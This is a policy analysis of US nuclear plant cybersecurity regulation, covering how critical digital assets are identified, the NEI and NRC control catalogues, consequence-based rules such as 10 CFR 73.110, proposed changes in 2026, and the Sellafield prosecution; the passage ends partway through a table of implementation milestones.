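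The agency also conceded that the number of CDAs "far exceeded" the estimates it had made when it wrote the rule, and that its 2009 analysis had therefore put the cost too low. When the rule was still a proposal, commenters had said that its cost estimates were too low. In its *Integrated Comment Responses Supporting Final Rule* (2008), the NRC agreed in part and revised some estimates upwards. Those comments concerned the whole package of security rules, not the cybersecurity section specifically. But two licensees told the commissioners in February 2014 that their cybersecurity costs were still running well above the revised analysis.

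### Sorting assets by consequence

The NRC's preferred remedy was guidance that NEI had written and the NRC had accepted. NEI 10-04 helps a licensee decide which devices are CDAs, and NEI 13-10 helps it decide how much protection each one needs.

The NRC accepted Revision 2 of NEI 10-04 in July 2012. Under that guidance, a device was a CDA if it performed an SSEP function, could harm one, or provided support that one needed. A device was also a CDA if it protected or monitored the network boundary around other CDAs. A device in the balance of plant was a CDA if compromising it could cause an unplanned reactor shutdown or a transient (a temporary disturbance in the plant's operation).

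NEI 13-10 keeps all these devices as CDAs but sorts them into direct and non-direct ones, with separate categories for emergency preparedness and the balance of plant. A licensee can give some CDAs a minimum set of protections, such as having no wireless connection, and can protect others by alternative means. In a letter on an earlier revision, Andersen (2017), an NRC division director, asked for changes to the answers that relied on the word "safety" and to the questions identifying non-direct CDAs. The NRC accepted Revision 6 in September 2017.

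A turbine control, for example, is a critical digital asset because tampering with it could shut the reactor down. But the plant's accident analysis already covers the loss of the turbine, and operators train to respond to it. NEI 13-10 therefore treats the control as less critical than one that could disable a safety function.

Pietrangelo already knew about this approach, because the NRC had endorsed the first version of NEI 13-10 four months before the petition. The petition argued that reducing the work for each asset would not solve the problem as long as the rule kept so many assets on the list. It also argued that guidance was less stable than a regulation, but the NRC continued with guidance.

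In July 2020 NEI proposed to shorten the balance-of-plant list as well. Gross wanted the list to include a device only if compromising it would cause a shutdown or transient that cut the plant's electrical output to zero within 15 minutes. NEI based the time limit on the newer CIP standards, which had replaced a fixed set of protections with protections that depended on a power station's importance to the grid. The proposal would put plants in a medium category if their loss would remove more than 1,500 megawatts from the grid, and in a high category if it would remove more than 3,000 megawatts. Certain plants that the grid especially depends on would also move to a higher category. Gross expected most nuclear plants to fall in the low category.

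This would give licensees a clearer test than "affecting reactivity", but one designed for blackouts rather than radiation, which is the rule's concern. An attack that cut a reactor's power by 40 percent and held it there would affect reactivity without reducing electrical output to zero. NEI argued that nuclear safety would not suffer, and a device that could harm a safety function would still be a CDA under another part of the guidance. The proposal is reasonable as long as the other parts of the guidance cover every device that matters to safety.

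By the time of its 2021 denial, the NRC had reviewed this proposal and similar ones for emergency preparedness and safety equipment. NEI planned to add the proposals to its guidance and submit that guidance for endorsement. The NRC also revised its own guide, RG 5.71, and Utility Dive reported that Revision 1 refers to the industry guidance on identifying CDAs. Unlike the rule for existing plants, which still starts from functions, section 73.110 for new reactors starts from consequences.

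### What the counts can show

The public figures are better for the period before the sorting than after it. In 2014, Pietrangelo put the number of assets at hundreds to thousands per site. NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* refers to thousands at each reactor and says that most have no connection to radiological safety. Both figures come from the trade group that wanted a narrower rule, but the NRC admitted that the numbers far exceeded its estimates, which broadly supports them.

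The NRC wrote in 2021 that it expected revised guidance to reduce both the number of CDAs and the cost. Its denial gives no count from before or after the changes, and no dollar figure for the underestimate. A count alone could also miss a drop in workload, because a plant that used NEI 13-10 to move 1,000 devices into a category with lighter protection would report the same number of CDAs even if its staff had much less to do. A useful comparison would give the number of CDAs in each category and the hours licensees spend on them.

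## The control lists in RG 5.71 and NEI 08-09

A licensee must protect the devices it identifies as critical digital assets (CDAs). The cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, sets the required result and lets each site choose the means, and the NRC still called it performance-based in June 2026. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) counts 147 security measures, or controls, in each of two guides: the NRC's RG 5.71 and the Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 08-09. Sites can choose their means, but 54 of the 55 operating American plants wrote their cybersecurity plans from NEI 08-09, and the other used RG 5.71.

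### From guidance to commitment

Neither guide is binding. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), the first version of RG 5.71, allowed licensees to use other methods that met the rule. But using a template that the NRC had already accepted was much safer, because a licensee with a different method would have had to persuade NRC reviewers that an unfamiliar plan met the rule's undefined standard of "high assurance".

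NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010) contains such a template. A licensee fills in the bracketed details, such as the site's name, and describes its own defensive strategy. NEI advises against changing the rest. Twenty of the 22 named contributors worked for power companies, so the industry largely wrote the list it now has to follow.

The template also turns the rule's required result into a set of tasks. A licensee that adopts the template states that it achieves high assurance by applying and documenting "baseline" controls and by running a programme to maintain them. Once the NRC approves the plan, that statement becomes part of the operating licence, and the licensee needs the agency's approval before making any change that would reduce the plan's effectiveness. A licensee that has promised to lock idle screens, for example, can't stop just because RG 5.71 was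 optional.

Under their approved plans, licensees must apply each of the 147 controls, justify a substitute, or show that the control is unnecessary. The inspector general's auditors write that licensees "must implement" the controls, which is nearly right for the plans but wrong for the guides. The plans therefore hold sites to a control catalogue, a fixed list of measures that the rule itself does not contain.

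### A list written for federal computers

Both guides draw on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for the federal government's information systems. When the NRC was writing RG 5.71, NIST's standards recommended more than 100 controls in 18 families. The NRC started from NIST's baseline for "high impact" systems, those whose failure would do the most harm, and adapted it to nuclear plants. It also used Special Publication 800-82, NIST's guide to securing industrial control systems.

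The NRC said it borrowed the list mainly because experts had reviewed NIST's work and industry had been able to comment on it, and because the controls addressed "well-understood" threats with equally well-understood countermeasures. NEI drew on the same two publications but used Revision 2 of the catalogue, while the NRC used the newer Revision 3.

The table shows how NEI 08-09 divides its controls, counted by the headings in its list of contents.

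| Group | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 23 | Giving users only the access they need, locking idle sessions, restricting wireless |
| Audit and accountability | 12 | Logging events, keeping accurate time stamps |
| System and communications protection | 21 | Preventing overload attacks, encrypting data, failing in a safe state |
| Identification and authentication | 9 | Passwords, checking the identity of devices |
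| System hardening | 5 | Removing unneeded programs, installing updates |
| Management and operational controls | 68 | Training, backups, maintenance, incident response, purchasing |

The first five groups are technical controls and have 70 headings between them. The total of 138 is nine short of the inspector general's figure, probably because some headings contain more than one control. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the controls in both guides cover an asset from its initial design to its retirement.

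### Security levels and one-way data flow

A licensee also arranges its networks in layers, so that an intruder who gets into an office computer must still cross several boundaries. RG 5.71 describes five security levels. In a typical layout, Level 0 is the internet, Level 1 is the corporate network, Level 2 is the site's business network, Level 3 holds the computers that collect plant data, and Level 4 holds the safety, security and control systems. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. A device at a lower level may not open a connection to a higher one. Plants that use NEI 08-09 describe their own version of this design in their plans, so the details vary.

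A data diode can enforce the one-way flow physically. It typically has a light transmitter on the protected side of a fibre-optic cable and only a receiver on the other side. Engineers in the office can see the pump's temperature, but their computers cannot send a command back through the cable. A firewall is less reliable because it depends on software rules, which someone can set wrongly or an attacker can change.

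This design would have stopped the Slammer worm from spreading from the corporate network to the plant network at Davis-Besse in 2003, because the worm, though only a single small packet, still had to travel inwards. It would not have kept out the later versions of Stuxnet, which people probably carried into Natanz by hand.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recognises five pathways by which someone could attack a CDA:

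- physical access
- the supply chain
- portable media and devices
- wired communications
- wireless communications

One-way data flow closes most of the wired path from outside. It has no effect on an infected replacement part, and it can increase use of the portable path because staff must carry software updates across the boundary by hand. NEI's 2018 addendum to NEI 08-09, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published, therefore treats the network design and the controls as a single strategy for all five pathways.

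### One control on one asset

Suppose operators use a control room workstation to start and stop a pump that cools the reactor. The workstation is a CDA, so the licensee has to assess it against each technical control, including session lock. This control locks the screen after a period without use and requires a login to unlock it. It is meant to stop someone from using another person's session at an unattended workstation.

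The licensee can deal with the control in three ways:

1. **Apply it.** Engineers check that the vendor's software can lock the screen without interrupting the pump, test this on a spare workstation, turn on the lock and record the setting.
2. **Justify an alternative.** During an accident, an operator might lose valuable seconds typing a password. The licensee could leave the screen unlocked and rely on guarded doors and on operators being in the room around the clock. It has to document its reasons and show that these measures protect the workstation at least as well as the lock would.
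3. **Show that the attack path does not exist.** If the workstation only displays readings and has no means of sending a command, a passer-by could do nothing with an open session. The licensee documents this analysis and leaves the control out.

The last two options require judgement. Guarded doors keep strangers out but do not stop an authorised employee from using a colleague's session, so the licensee may also need a second operator in the room or a log of every command. A claim that the display accepts no commands would be wrong if someone could plug a keyboard into an open port.

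At the end, the licensee has one documented decision about one control on one device.

### How the work multiplies

A hypothetical plant with 1,000 CDAs would fall within the range of hundreds to thousands that licensees reported in 2014. If its licensee assessed each asset separately against the 70 technical headings in NEI 08-09, it would have to make 70,000 decisions. At ten minutes each, these would take about 11,700 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work for one person.

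The 68 management and operational headings mostly apply once per site, not once per asset. One training programme covers every asset, and so does one procedure for screening visitors. Multiplying all 138 headings by 1,000 assets would give 138,000 decisions, but it would count the same training programme 1,000 times. Some site-wide controls, such as backups, still require work on individual devices.

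| Method | Calculation | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Assess every asset separately | 1,000 × 70 | 70,000 |
| Group identical devices into 50 types | 50 × 70 | 3,500, plus a check that each device matches its type |
| Give 700 lower-consequence assets ten basic protections each | (300 × 70) + (700 × 10) | 28,000 |
| Site-wide controls, under any method | 68 × 1 | 68 |

The third method is a simplified version of NEI 13-10, the industry guidance that sorts assets by consequence. The NRC writes that this guidance streamlined the application of controls to many CDAs. The agency accepted a newer version in May 2022 (Sampson, 2022, *NRC Review of NEI 13-10, Cyber Security Control Assessments, Revision 7*).

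The number of CDAs affects the workload more than the number of controls in the catalogue. Removing a device that doesn't belong on the CDA list eliminates 70 decisions, which would otherwise have to be repeated when the device changes, while removing a site-wide control eliminates only one. This is why NEI's 2014 petition concentrated on which assets the rule covered.

### The case for a catalogue

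A catalogue gives a licensee specific tasks, such as "remove unnecessary services and programs." The rule's phrase "adequately protected" is harder to act on because it could mean almost anything to a plant engineer with no background in computer security. The list also prompts the licensee to consider weaknesses it might otherwise miss.

NEI 08-09 has controls that address almost every mistake made at Davis-Besse. The plant's computer engineers did not know about Microsoft's patch, and the guide has controls for following security alerts and fixing known flaws. A consultant's data line bypassed the firewall, and the guide has a control for insecure and rogue connections. These controls might not have changed the outcome, but an approved plan would have made somebody at the plant responsible for each of them.

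A common list also makes plants easier to compare. When 54 of them use the same template, staff can move between sites without learning a new system, and one plant can use another's solution to the same problem. Suppliers can design equipment for requirements that nearly all their American nuclear customers share.

The catalogue of controls also makes inspection easier. NRC inspectors have about a week at each site and can examine only a sample of its assets. With a catalogue, they can pick a device and a control, then ask for evidence that the licensee applied the control or justified not doing so. If each licensee had invented its own method, inspectors would first have to work out whether it made sense. This advantage is limited, though, because the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that neither guide has enough detail on how thoroughly a licensee must apply each control, which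 leaves room for disputes during inspections.

### The case against

The decisions take time that engineers could spend on the few devices whose failure would be most dangerous. Applying the same list of controls to every asset makes this worse, because a licensee then does as much paperwork for a hand-held calibration device as for a pump controller. NEI 13-10 mainly addresses this problem, which suggests that the original design was too uniform.

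The list also goes out of date. NEI's April 2010 template is based on Revision 2 of NIST's catalogue, and NIST had issued Revision 5 by September 2020. NIST's improvements don't automatically apply to a plant, because its commitments are in its own approved plan. The plant can use newer methods as alternatives, but it must show that they are as good as the old ones. This discourages it from replacing an outdated control that it already meets.

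Some controls fit office computers better than plant equipment. NEI 08-09 has three headings on name resolution, the service that converts website names into numerical addresses. A controller that only opens and closes a valve may never use this service, but the licensee still has to document why the controls do not apply. Other controls can interfere with the equipment's main function. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible for email, but it could shut an operator out during an emergency. The guides allow alternatives in such cases, so the extra work is mostly analysis, as long as licensees use the alternatives and do not apply an unsuitable control because it is easier to defend to an inspector.

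If the common catalogue omits an important measure, 54 plants may omit it too. An attacker who finds a way around the standard defences at one plant would also find the others easier to attack.

### Would the DBT attacker fail?

A plant that has properly addressed all 147 controls has closed many of the routes that attackers commonly use. This helps a lot, since the UK National Cyber Security Centre judged that good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. But the rule requires protection up to the design basis threat (DBT), and addressing every control is weak evidence that a plant has that level of protection.

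One reason is that the NRC adapted the controls from a federal baseline chosen by how much harm a failure could do. It did not publicly start with an attacker of a certain skill and work out what would stop that attacker. Even so, it wrote that licensees should adopt these standards to satisfy the requirement to defend against the DBT. In the NEI template, a licensee commits to protecting against the DBT characteristics in RG 5.69, which is safeguards information. That restricted guide may connect those characteristics to particular controls, but outsiders cannot check. The public guides do not measure how much skill, time or money an attacker would need to get past the complete set of controls.

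Another reason is that an inspector can find every control in place and still not know how well they work together. For example, a technician's laptop might have to pass a virus scan and a check of its software against a trusted copy, and be restricted in which ports it can use. If, for illustration, each measure missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But it is doubtful that the misses would be unrelated, because a well-funded attacker can study all three measures and write malware to avoid them together. The chance of success could then be far higher.

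A plant could have had the control for malicious code in place and still missed the early version of Stuxnet. According to Langner, that version went unrecognised for years after someone submitted a sample for virus scanning. Other controls, such as software integrity checks, might have caught it, but the licensee could not determine whether they did from a list of completed controls.

The NRC met the same problem with armed attackers when its early mock attacks succeeded at nearly half the plants it tested. In a comparable cybersecurity test, skilled testers with the assumed attacker's resources would try to affect an SSEP function, perhaps on a copy of the plant's equipment to avoid endangering a running reactor. The catalogue would still be useful for deciding what to build, and the test would show how well those defenses worked.

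### The 2023 revision of RG 5.71

The NRC issued Revision 1 of RG 5.71 in February 2023, thirteen years after the original. The NRC's draft, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), updated the guide to reflect Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue, lessons from inspections and attacks, and new technology. It also added guidance on balance-of-plant equipment and on adjusting protection to risk.

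The NRC's final notice, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), announced that the revised guide would refer to industry guidance. The NRC also clarified its advice on layered defence and drew on newer IAEA material. According to Utility Dive, the new version is 160 pages long.

The revision had little direct effect on operating plants because they had already committed to approved plans, all but one of which came from NEI's 2010 template. NEI and the NRC updated that template separately from the revision, through addenda that clarified individual controls.

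NEI finished a full replacement, Revision 7, in April 2025. NRC staff had given feedback to the industry on the proposed changes at a meeting that February (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2025). InfraShield's *NEI 2026 Cyber Security Implementation Workshop* (2026) reports that the NRC has since accepted Revision 7 for licensees that choose it, and that the Salem, Hope Creek and Prairie Island plants were early to adopt it. The revision sets clearer expectations for managing vulnerabilities, wireless equipment and layered defence.

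InfraShield sells cybersecurity services to nuclear plants, so it has an interest in the subject. But it did ask whether spending millions of dollars over several years on the change would reduce inspection findings and repeated work or only move the work elsewhere. Plants expect some of their savings to come from cutting their lists of CDAs, which fits the arithmetic above. Each site must also ensure that switching does not make its approved plan less effective.

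### The June 2026 draft, DG-5085

On June 23, 2026, the NRC released DG-5085, the draft second revision of RG 5.71, together with its proposal to rewrite much of its security regulation. The NRC (2026) presented the package as replacing prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework. By the NRC's own description, the cybersecurity rule for existing plants was already performance-based, so the main reduction is in the guidance.

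The draft would cut about 19 percent of the controls. Applied to the inspector general's count of 147, that would leave about 119. The NRC says it wants to focus on safety and security over "general cybersecurity hygiene", which usually means the routine precautions any organisation would take with its computers. The draft would also let licensees take credit for good practices they already follow, even if RG 5.71 does not specify them. The NRC aims to reduce the regulatory burden while keeping reasonable assurance of protection.

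The NRC's notice does not list the controls that would be cut, so the work saved is hard to estimate. At the hypothetical plant with 1,000 CDAs, cutting 28 technical controls would remove up to 28,000 decisions, while cutting 28 site-wide controls would remove only 28.

Whether the cut is safe also depends on which controls the NRC means by hygiene. The NRC could probably drop a requirement to display a warning message at login without affecting a reactor, but dropping a requirement to follow security alerts or install patches would be a mistake, because neglect of these tasks let Slammer into Davis-Besse. The provision on existing practices could reduce the risk if licensees keep taking such precautions. But a practice that is no longer in the plan is easier to abandon when budgets are tight and harder for an inspector to enforce.

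Any effect on today's plants would be slow. DG-5085 would be optional guidance even in final form, and only one operating plant based its plan on RG 5.71. The other 54 would keep their present commitments until they changed their plans, and they would need the NRC's approval before making any change that made a plan less effective.

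## Rules that set protection by consequence, from fuel plants to new reactors

A consequence-based approach, an alternative to a control catalogue, starts with the harm an attacker could cause, works back to the devices that could cause it, and sets the strength of protection by how bad the harm would be. The NRC drafted a rule of this kind for nuclear fuel plants in the 2010s but never finished it. It adopted one for advanced reactors, 10 CFR 73.110, in March 2026, and three months later proposed offering it to all new reactor applicants. No operating American plant uses 73.110 yet, so it has no inspection record. Britain has used a related approach for longer, and its record includes the criminal conviction of Sellafield Ltd in 2024.

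### The unfinished rule for fuel plants

Fuel cycle facilities process uranium into reactor fuel. They have no running reactor to cool, so their worst events differ from those at power reactors. A thief might take material that could be used in a weapon, workers might accidentally start a chain reaction in a tank, or a ruptured cylinder might release uranium hexafluoride, which forms a corrosive acid in moist air. The NRC wrote the functions in its 2009 cybersecurity rule for power reactors, and they fit fuel cycle facilities poorly.

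The NRC began with a regulatory basis, a document that explains why a rule is needed. It published a draft in September 2015 and received nine comment submissions from industry and nongovernmental organisations. The notice of the final version, the NRC's *Cyber Security at Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2016), announced a rule to address "safety, security, and safeguards consequences of concern". Safeguards here means tracking nuclear material so that nobody can remove it unnoticed.

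NRC staff filled in the details in a proposed rule sent to the commissioners in October 2017. They called a consequence "active" if the cyber attack would cause it directly, for example by overheating a cylinder until it burst. They called it "latent" if the attack would disable something, such as a theft alarm, that the plant needs only when another event occurs. The safety thresholds included a radiation dose of 25 rem to any person and chemical exposure with serious, long-lasting health effects.

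The grading depended mainly on the material at the plant. Category I plants, which hold large amounts of weapons-usable material, would have had to consider sabotage and theft by the attackers in the DBT. Plants with less dangerous material would have had fewer consequences to consider, but every plant would have had to consider the safety consequences.

A device needed protection only if compromising it would lead to a listed consequence and the plant had no other protected means of preventing that consequence. Staff called such a device a vital digital asset. If a mechanical relief valve would keep the cylinder from bursting whatever the heater's controller did, the licensee could leave the controller off its list. Under the reactor rule, such a backup usually reduces the protection a device needs but does not take it off the list.

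The draft never became a regulation. The NRC describes the cybersecurity changes in its June 2026 proposal as changes for power reactors, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed no cybersecurity rule for fuel plants among the rules it was tracking in September 2026. Fuel plants must still follow the security orders the NRC issued after 2001, and Category I plants must also defend against the DBT.

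### What 10 CFR 73.110 requires

The NRC had more success with new reactors. In a 2019 law, Congress told it to write licensing rules for many reactor technologies, including designs not cooled by water. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the agency finished these rules, known as Part 53, more than a year before the deadline at the end of 2027. A company that licenses a reactor under Part 53 can follow either the 2009 cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, or the new section 73.110.

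The text of section 73.110, in eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, calls for a cybersecurity programme "commensurate with the potential consequences" of cyber attacks. The programme must provide "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection against attacks that could cause either of these consequences:

- Release of radiation: the attack harms safety, security or emergency preparedness functions of digital assets that prevent a release of fission products with offsite doses above a set limit.
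- Loss of physical security: the attack harms security functions of digital assets that the plant needs to meet its physical security requirements.

Fission products are the radioactive remains of split atoms. The rule's dose limit comes from another section of Part 53. The equivalent limit in the older licensing rules is 25 rem, about eighty times the dose an average American receives from natural sources in a year.

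This gives a licensee a numerical threshold that 73.54 lacks. The assumed attacker is no more clearly defined, however, because both rules require protection up to the DBT.

Paragraph (b)(1) requires the licensee to analyse the possible consequences of cyber attacks on its systems and identify the assets it must protect. The licensee must include this analysis in its cybersecurity plan, so NRC reviewers can question it before the plant operates, which they may not be able to do under 73.54. Procedures and supporting technical documents can stay at the site, where inspectors may examine them.

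Most of the other duties resemble those in 73.54, but the amount of work depends on the consequences. The interval between reviews also depends on how important each part of the programme is to safety. The reviewers must be independent of the people who run the programme.

### From accident scenarios to controls

The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024), a draft of Regulatory Guide (RG) 5.96, describes one acceptable way to do the analysis, starting with the whole plant and narrowing to particular systems. The licensee first looks for accidents an attacker could cause through computers and break-ins a cyber attack could make easier. It then works out which plant functions the attacker would have to misuse and which systems perform them. It also considers the sequence of technical steps the attacker would need.

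The licensee then sorts the systems into "critical" and "most critical", with different measures for each, and identifies the digital assets in them. The draft takes its controls from the appendices of RG 5.71, the guide for existing reactors. A licensee that follows the draft still uses those controls, but only after the analysis has excluded devices that could not cause a listed consequence.

The draft also covers blended cyber and physical attacks, which the public DBT does not address.

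### One reactor under both rules

A hypothetical small reactor uses helium to cool its fuel. Ceramic coatings on the fuel hold in the fission products at high temperatures. If the circulators that move the helium stop, enough heat escapes through the reactor vessel to prevent serious damage. The licensee calculates that the worst release after a circulator failure would give a person at the site boundary a dose of 2 rem.

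One attack in the analysis could have much worse consequences. If someone pulled out the control rods, which slow the chain reaction, and blocked the automatic shutdown at the same time, the fuel could overheat and cause an offsite dose of 40 rem. The table applies each rule to this reactor, assuming a limit of 25 rem.

| Device | 10 CFR 73.54 | 10 CFR 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown system | Covered | Covered, with the strongest protection |
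| Control rod controller | Covered | Covered, with the strongest protection |
| Helium circulator controller | Covered if it is important to safety or can affect the chain reaction | Not covered, unless it offers a route to the rod controller or shutdown system |
| Turbine control | Covered if it can affect the chain reaction | Same as the circulator controller |
| System for alerting offsite officials | Covered | Probably not covered, because an alert cannot prevent a release |
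| Computer that controls the doors to the fuel store | Covered | Covered if the plant needs it to meet its physical security requirements |
| Unconnected computer for reading manuals | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose the licensee would have to list 200 devices under 73.54 but only 40 under 73.110. If it assessed each device separately against the 70 technical headings in NEI 08-09, it would make 14,000 decisions under the older rule and 2,800 under the newer one. It could reduce the 14,000 by sorting its devices under NEI 13-10, the industry guidance on lower-consequence devices, but all 200 would still be on the list.

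The newer rule also gives the designer a reason to remove the danger. The company could add a shutdown circuit of simple wired switches, which no software can block. The attack on the control rods would no longer cause a 40 rem dose, and the rod controller might not need protection under 73.110. Under 73.54, the controller would probably stay on the list because it would still perform a safety function. This incentive is most useful for reactors not yet built, because changing a drawing is much cheaper than rebuilding a finished plant.

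However, leaving a device off the list is safe only if the analysis is right. Engineers often study accidents by assuming that equipment fails by chance, and they may treat several failures at the worst moment as too unlikely to matter. An attacker can cause those failures deliberately, as Stuxnet's developers did at Natanz. If the licensee of the helium reactor overlooked a dangerous combination of failures involving the circulators, their controllers might have no required protection. The longer list under 73.54 wastes effort on harmless devices but partly protects the plant against mistakes in the analysis.

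A licensee also has to consider how the devices are connected. If the circulator and rod controllers share a network, an attacker might use one to reach the other. The licensee would have to separate them or protect the route between them, even though the circulators themselves could not cause a dose above the limit.

The rule is less clear about emergency preparedness. It protects emergency functions that "prevent" a release resulting in high doses, but emergency systems mostly help people avoid exposure after a release. A strict reading would exclude nearly all of them, including the alert system in the table. A more generous reading would include a system if people needed its warning to stay below the dose limit. The NRC should settle this in guidance, since a loose phrase in the 2009 rule led to years of argument over which devices the rule covered.

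### What the June 2026 proposal would change

Under the June 2026 proposal, new applicants under the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, could also choose between 73.54 and 73.110. Part 50 requires separate permits to build and operate a reactor, while Part 52 can combine them in one licence. The NRC argues that protection graded by consequence can accommodate designs with very different risks. A conventional large reactor could use 73.110 but would probably gain less from it, because more of its digital systems could contribute to a large release.

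The proposal would keep operating plants under 73.54 but would no longer tie reviews of their cybersecurity programmes to the physical security programme. It would also abolish separate cyber event reports. The accompanying draft guidance would shorten the list of controls in RG 5.71 and revise RG 5.96.

These are small parts of a broad proposal. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) called the 253-page document an "omnibus" of loosely related changes, from random drug testing to spent fuel storage. Chairman Ho Nieh defended the proposal in an NRC press release, saying the agency's security rules had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past".

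The proposal would also base physical security on consequences. Plants currently have to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. The new objective would be to prevent any release above the dose limits in the licensing rules. A licensee that chose this approach would look for "achievable target sets", combinations of equipment that DBT attackers could disable and whose loss would lead to a release above the limit. If it found none, even without relying on guards or operators, it would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule. It would still have to follow the cybersecurity rule where applicable.

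Other changes would affect the guards. Plants could rely entirely on police or other offsite responders if the commission approved. Licensees would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually.

### "High assurance" and "reasonable assurance"

The proposal would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in six places in the security regulations, including the opening paragraph of 73.54. The NRC bases this on its commissioners' 2016 decision that the two terms are equivalent. In that decision, which concerned the future of force-on-force inspections, the commissioners also said that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

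The NRC has a fair argument that changing "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance" would make little practical difference. It has never publicly tied either phrase to a probability that a defence would work, and it already uses "reasonable assurance" in 73.110. If "high assurance" were stricter, the NRC would be asking more of operating plants than of new reactors that follow 73.110.

But an ordinary reader would expect "high" to mean more than "reasonable", and people use the words to settle disputes. An inspector who thinks a measure is too weak might find it harder to insist on a stronger one under the new wording, whatever the commissioners decided in 2016. The effect on operating plants would at least be gradual, because nearly all their cybersecurity plans promise "high assurance" until licensees change them.

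### Which parts the critics object to

The Union of Concerned Scientists published its objections, which concern physical attacks, on the day the NRC released the proposal. The group did not criticise the choice between cybersecurity rules or the new wording on assurance.

The group's main complaint was that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By official estimates, that accident gave nobody offsite a dose of more than about 0.1 rem, far below 25 rem. The group also argued that police have other duties, might arrive late and lack the training to replace a plant's own guards. The NRC replies that existing plants can meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage. That addresses the concern only for plants that keep their present defences, but the proposal would also let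 plants change those defences.

The argument about Three Mile Island also applies to 73.110, though the Union of Concerned Scientists did not make the connection. Both rules use a dose limit to define what a licensee must prevent. A cyber attack that damaged a reactor and exposed people nearby to 10 rem would fall below a 25 rem threshold, though most people would consider it a disaster. A critic who thinks the limit is too high for armed attacks should also object to it for cyber attacks.

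The group also criticised the NRC for abolishing its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. That office had handled cybersecurity too, so losing it could affect how well the agency enforces either cybersecurity rule. But the group welcomed one part of the proposal, which would require stronger protection against theft for some of the more highly enriched fuels that new reactors may use.

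### Status in December 2026

In early December 2026, the June package was still a proposal, and only Part 53 applicants could choose 73.110. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 had given the NRC eighteen months, until November 23, 2026, to overhaul its regulations. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), dated February 2, listed November 23 as the publication date for the final security rule. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials expected to meet the order's deadline.

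By September, the planned date had moved to January 12, 2027, seven weeks after the deadline. On October 28, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the NRC had just finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. This was a different rule, which lets applicants use test data and analyses from government reactor programmes.

The public record is less clear about how long people had to comment on the security proposal. The original deadline was July 27, a month after publication. On July 17 the agency released *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), but in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance still gave July 27 as the closing date.

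### Britain and the Sellafield prosecution

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has used outcome-based regulation for nuclear security since 2017, when it published its *Security Assessment Principles*. The principles describe what good security should achieve, and inspectors use them to judge whether an operator's arrangements are adequate. One of the ten fundamental principles covers cybersecurity and information protection. Each operator proposes its own methods in a security plan and must justify them with evidence. Once ONR approves the plan, failing to follow it is an offence.

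Sellafield Ltd is the state-owned company that runs Sellafield, a large site in north-west England that stores nuclear waste, spent fuel and plutonium. In June 2024, it pleaded guilty to three offences under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, covering failings between 2019 and 2023. It had failed to:

- adequately protect sensitive nuclear information on its computer network
- arrange annual security checks of its operational technology, the computers that control equipment, by an authorised tester
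- arrange the same annual checks of its information technology

On October 2, 2024, Westminster Magistrates' Court fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs. ONR said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The Guardian had reported in December 2023 that hackers linked to Russia and China had broken into the site's networks, but the company and the government said they had no records or evidence of a successful attack.

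In all three offences, Sellafield failed to follow its own approved plan. For the missed checks, ONR had to prove only that the company had not arranged tests it had promised, not that its defences would have failed against a particular attacker. An outcome-based regulator therefore still needs some commitments specific enough to enforce. Approved cybersecurity plans give the NRC similar commitments.

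The Sellafield case shows that an operator can fall short for about four years under a system that lets it choose its methods. It does not show that a fixed catalogue would have worked better, because Sellafield Ltd neglected annual checks by an authorised tester, which are as specific as most entries in RG 5.71. Regular outside testing is especially important when operators choose their own methods, since an inspector cannot judge the result just by checking for a standard set of measures.

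The offence over sensitive information also shows that the computers a rule protects depend on which consequences the regulator lists. Copying a document does not release radiation, so 73.110 might require protection for the computer that stores it only if the plant's physical security depended on that computer. The NRC protects safeguards information under separate rules, which would have to cover much of what ONR prosecuted as a cybersecurity failing.

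## Inspections during the phased introduction, 2013 to 2021

The NRC issued its cybersecurity rule in March 2009 but did not start inspecting plants against the whole rule until the summer of 2017. It finished those inspections in June 2021. The rule set a deadline for submitting a cybersecurity plan and a proposed schedule but no date for carrying out the plan, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

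The NRC's *Description of Milestones 1–8 of 10 CFR 73.54 Implementation* explains that licensees' completion dates varied widely because of technical and operational problems at individual sites. To get an acceptable level of protection in the meantime, NRC staff worked with the industry to set seven interim milestones, which licensees committed to meet by December 31, 2012. The eighth milestone, full implementation, followed at the end of 2017.

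### The eight milestones

| Milestone | What the licensee had to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Assessment team | Form a team from operations, security, engineering, information technology, digital controls and emergency preparedness |
| 2. Asset list | Identify and document critical systems and critical digital assets (CDAs) |
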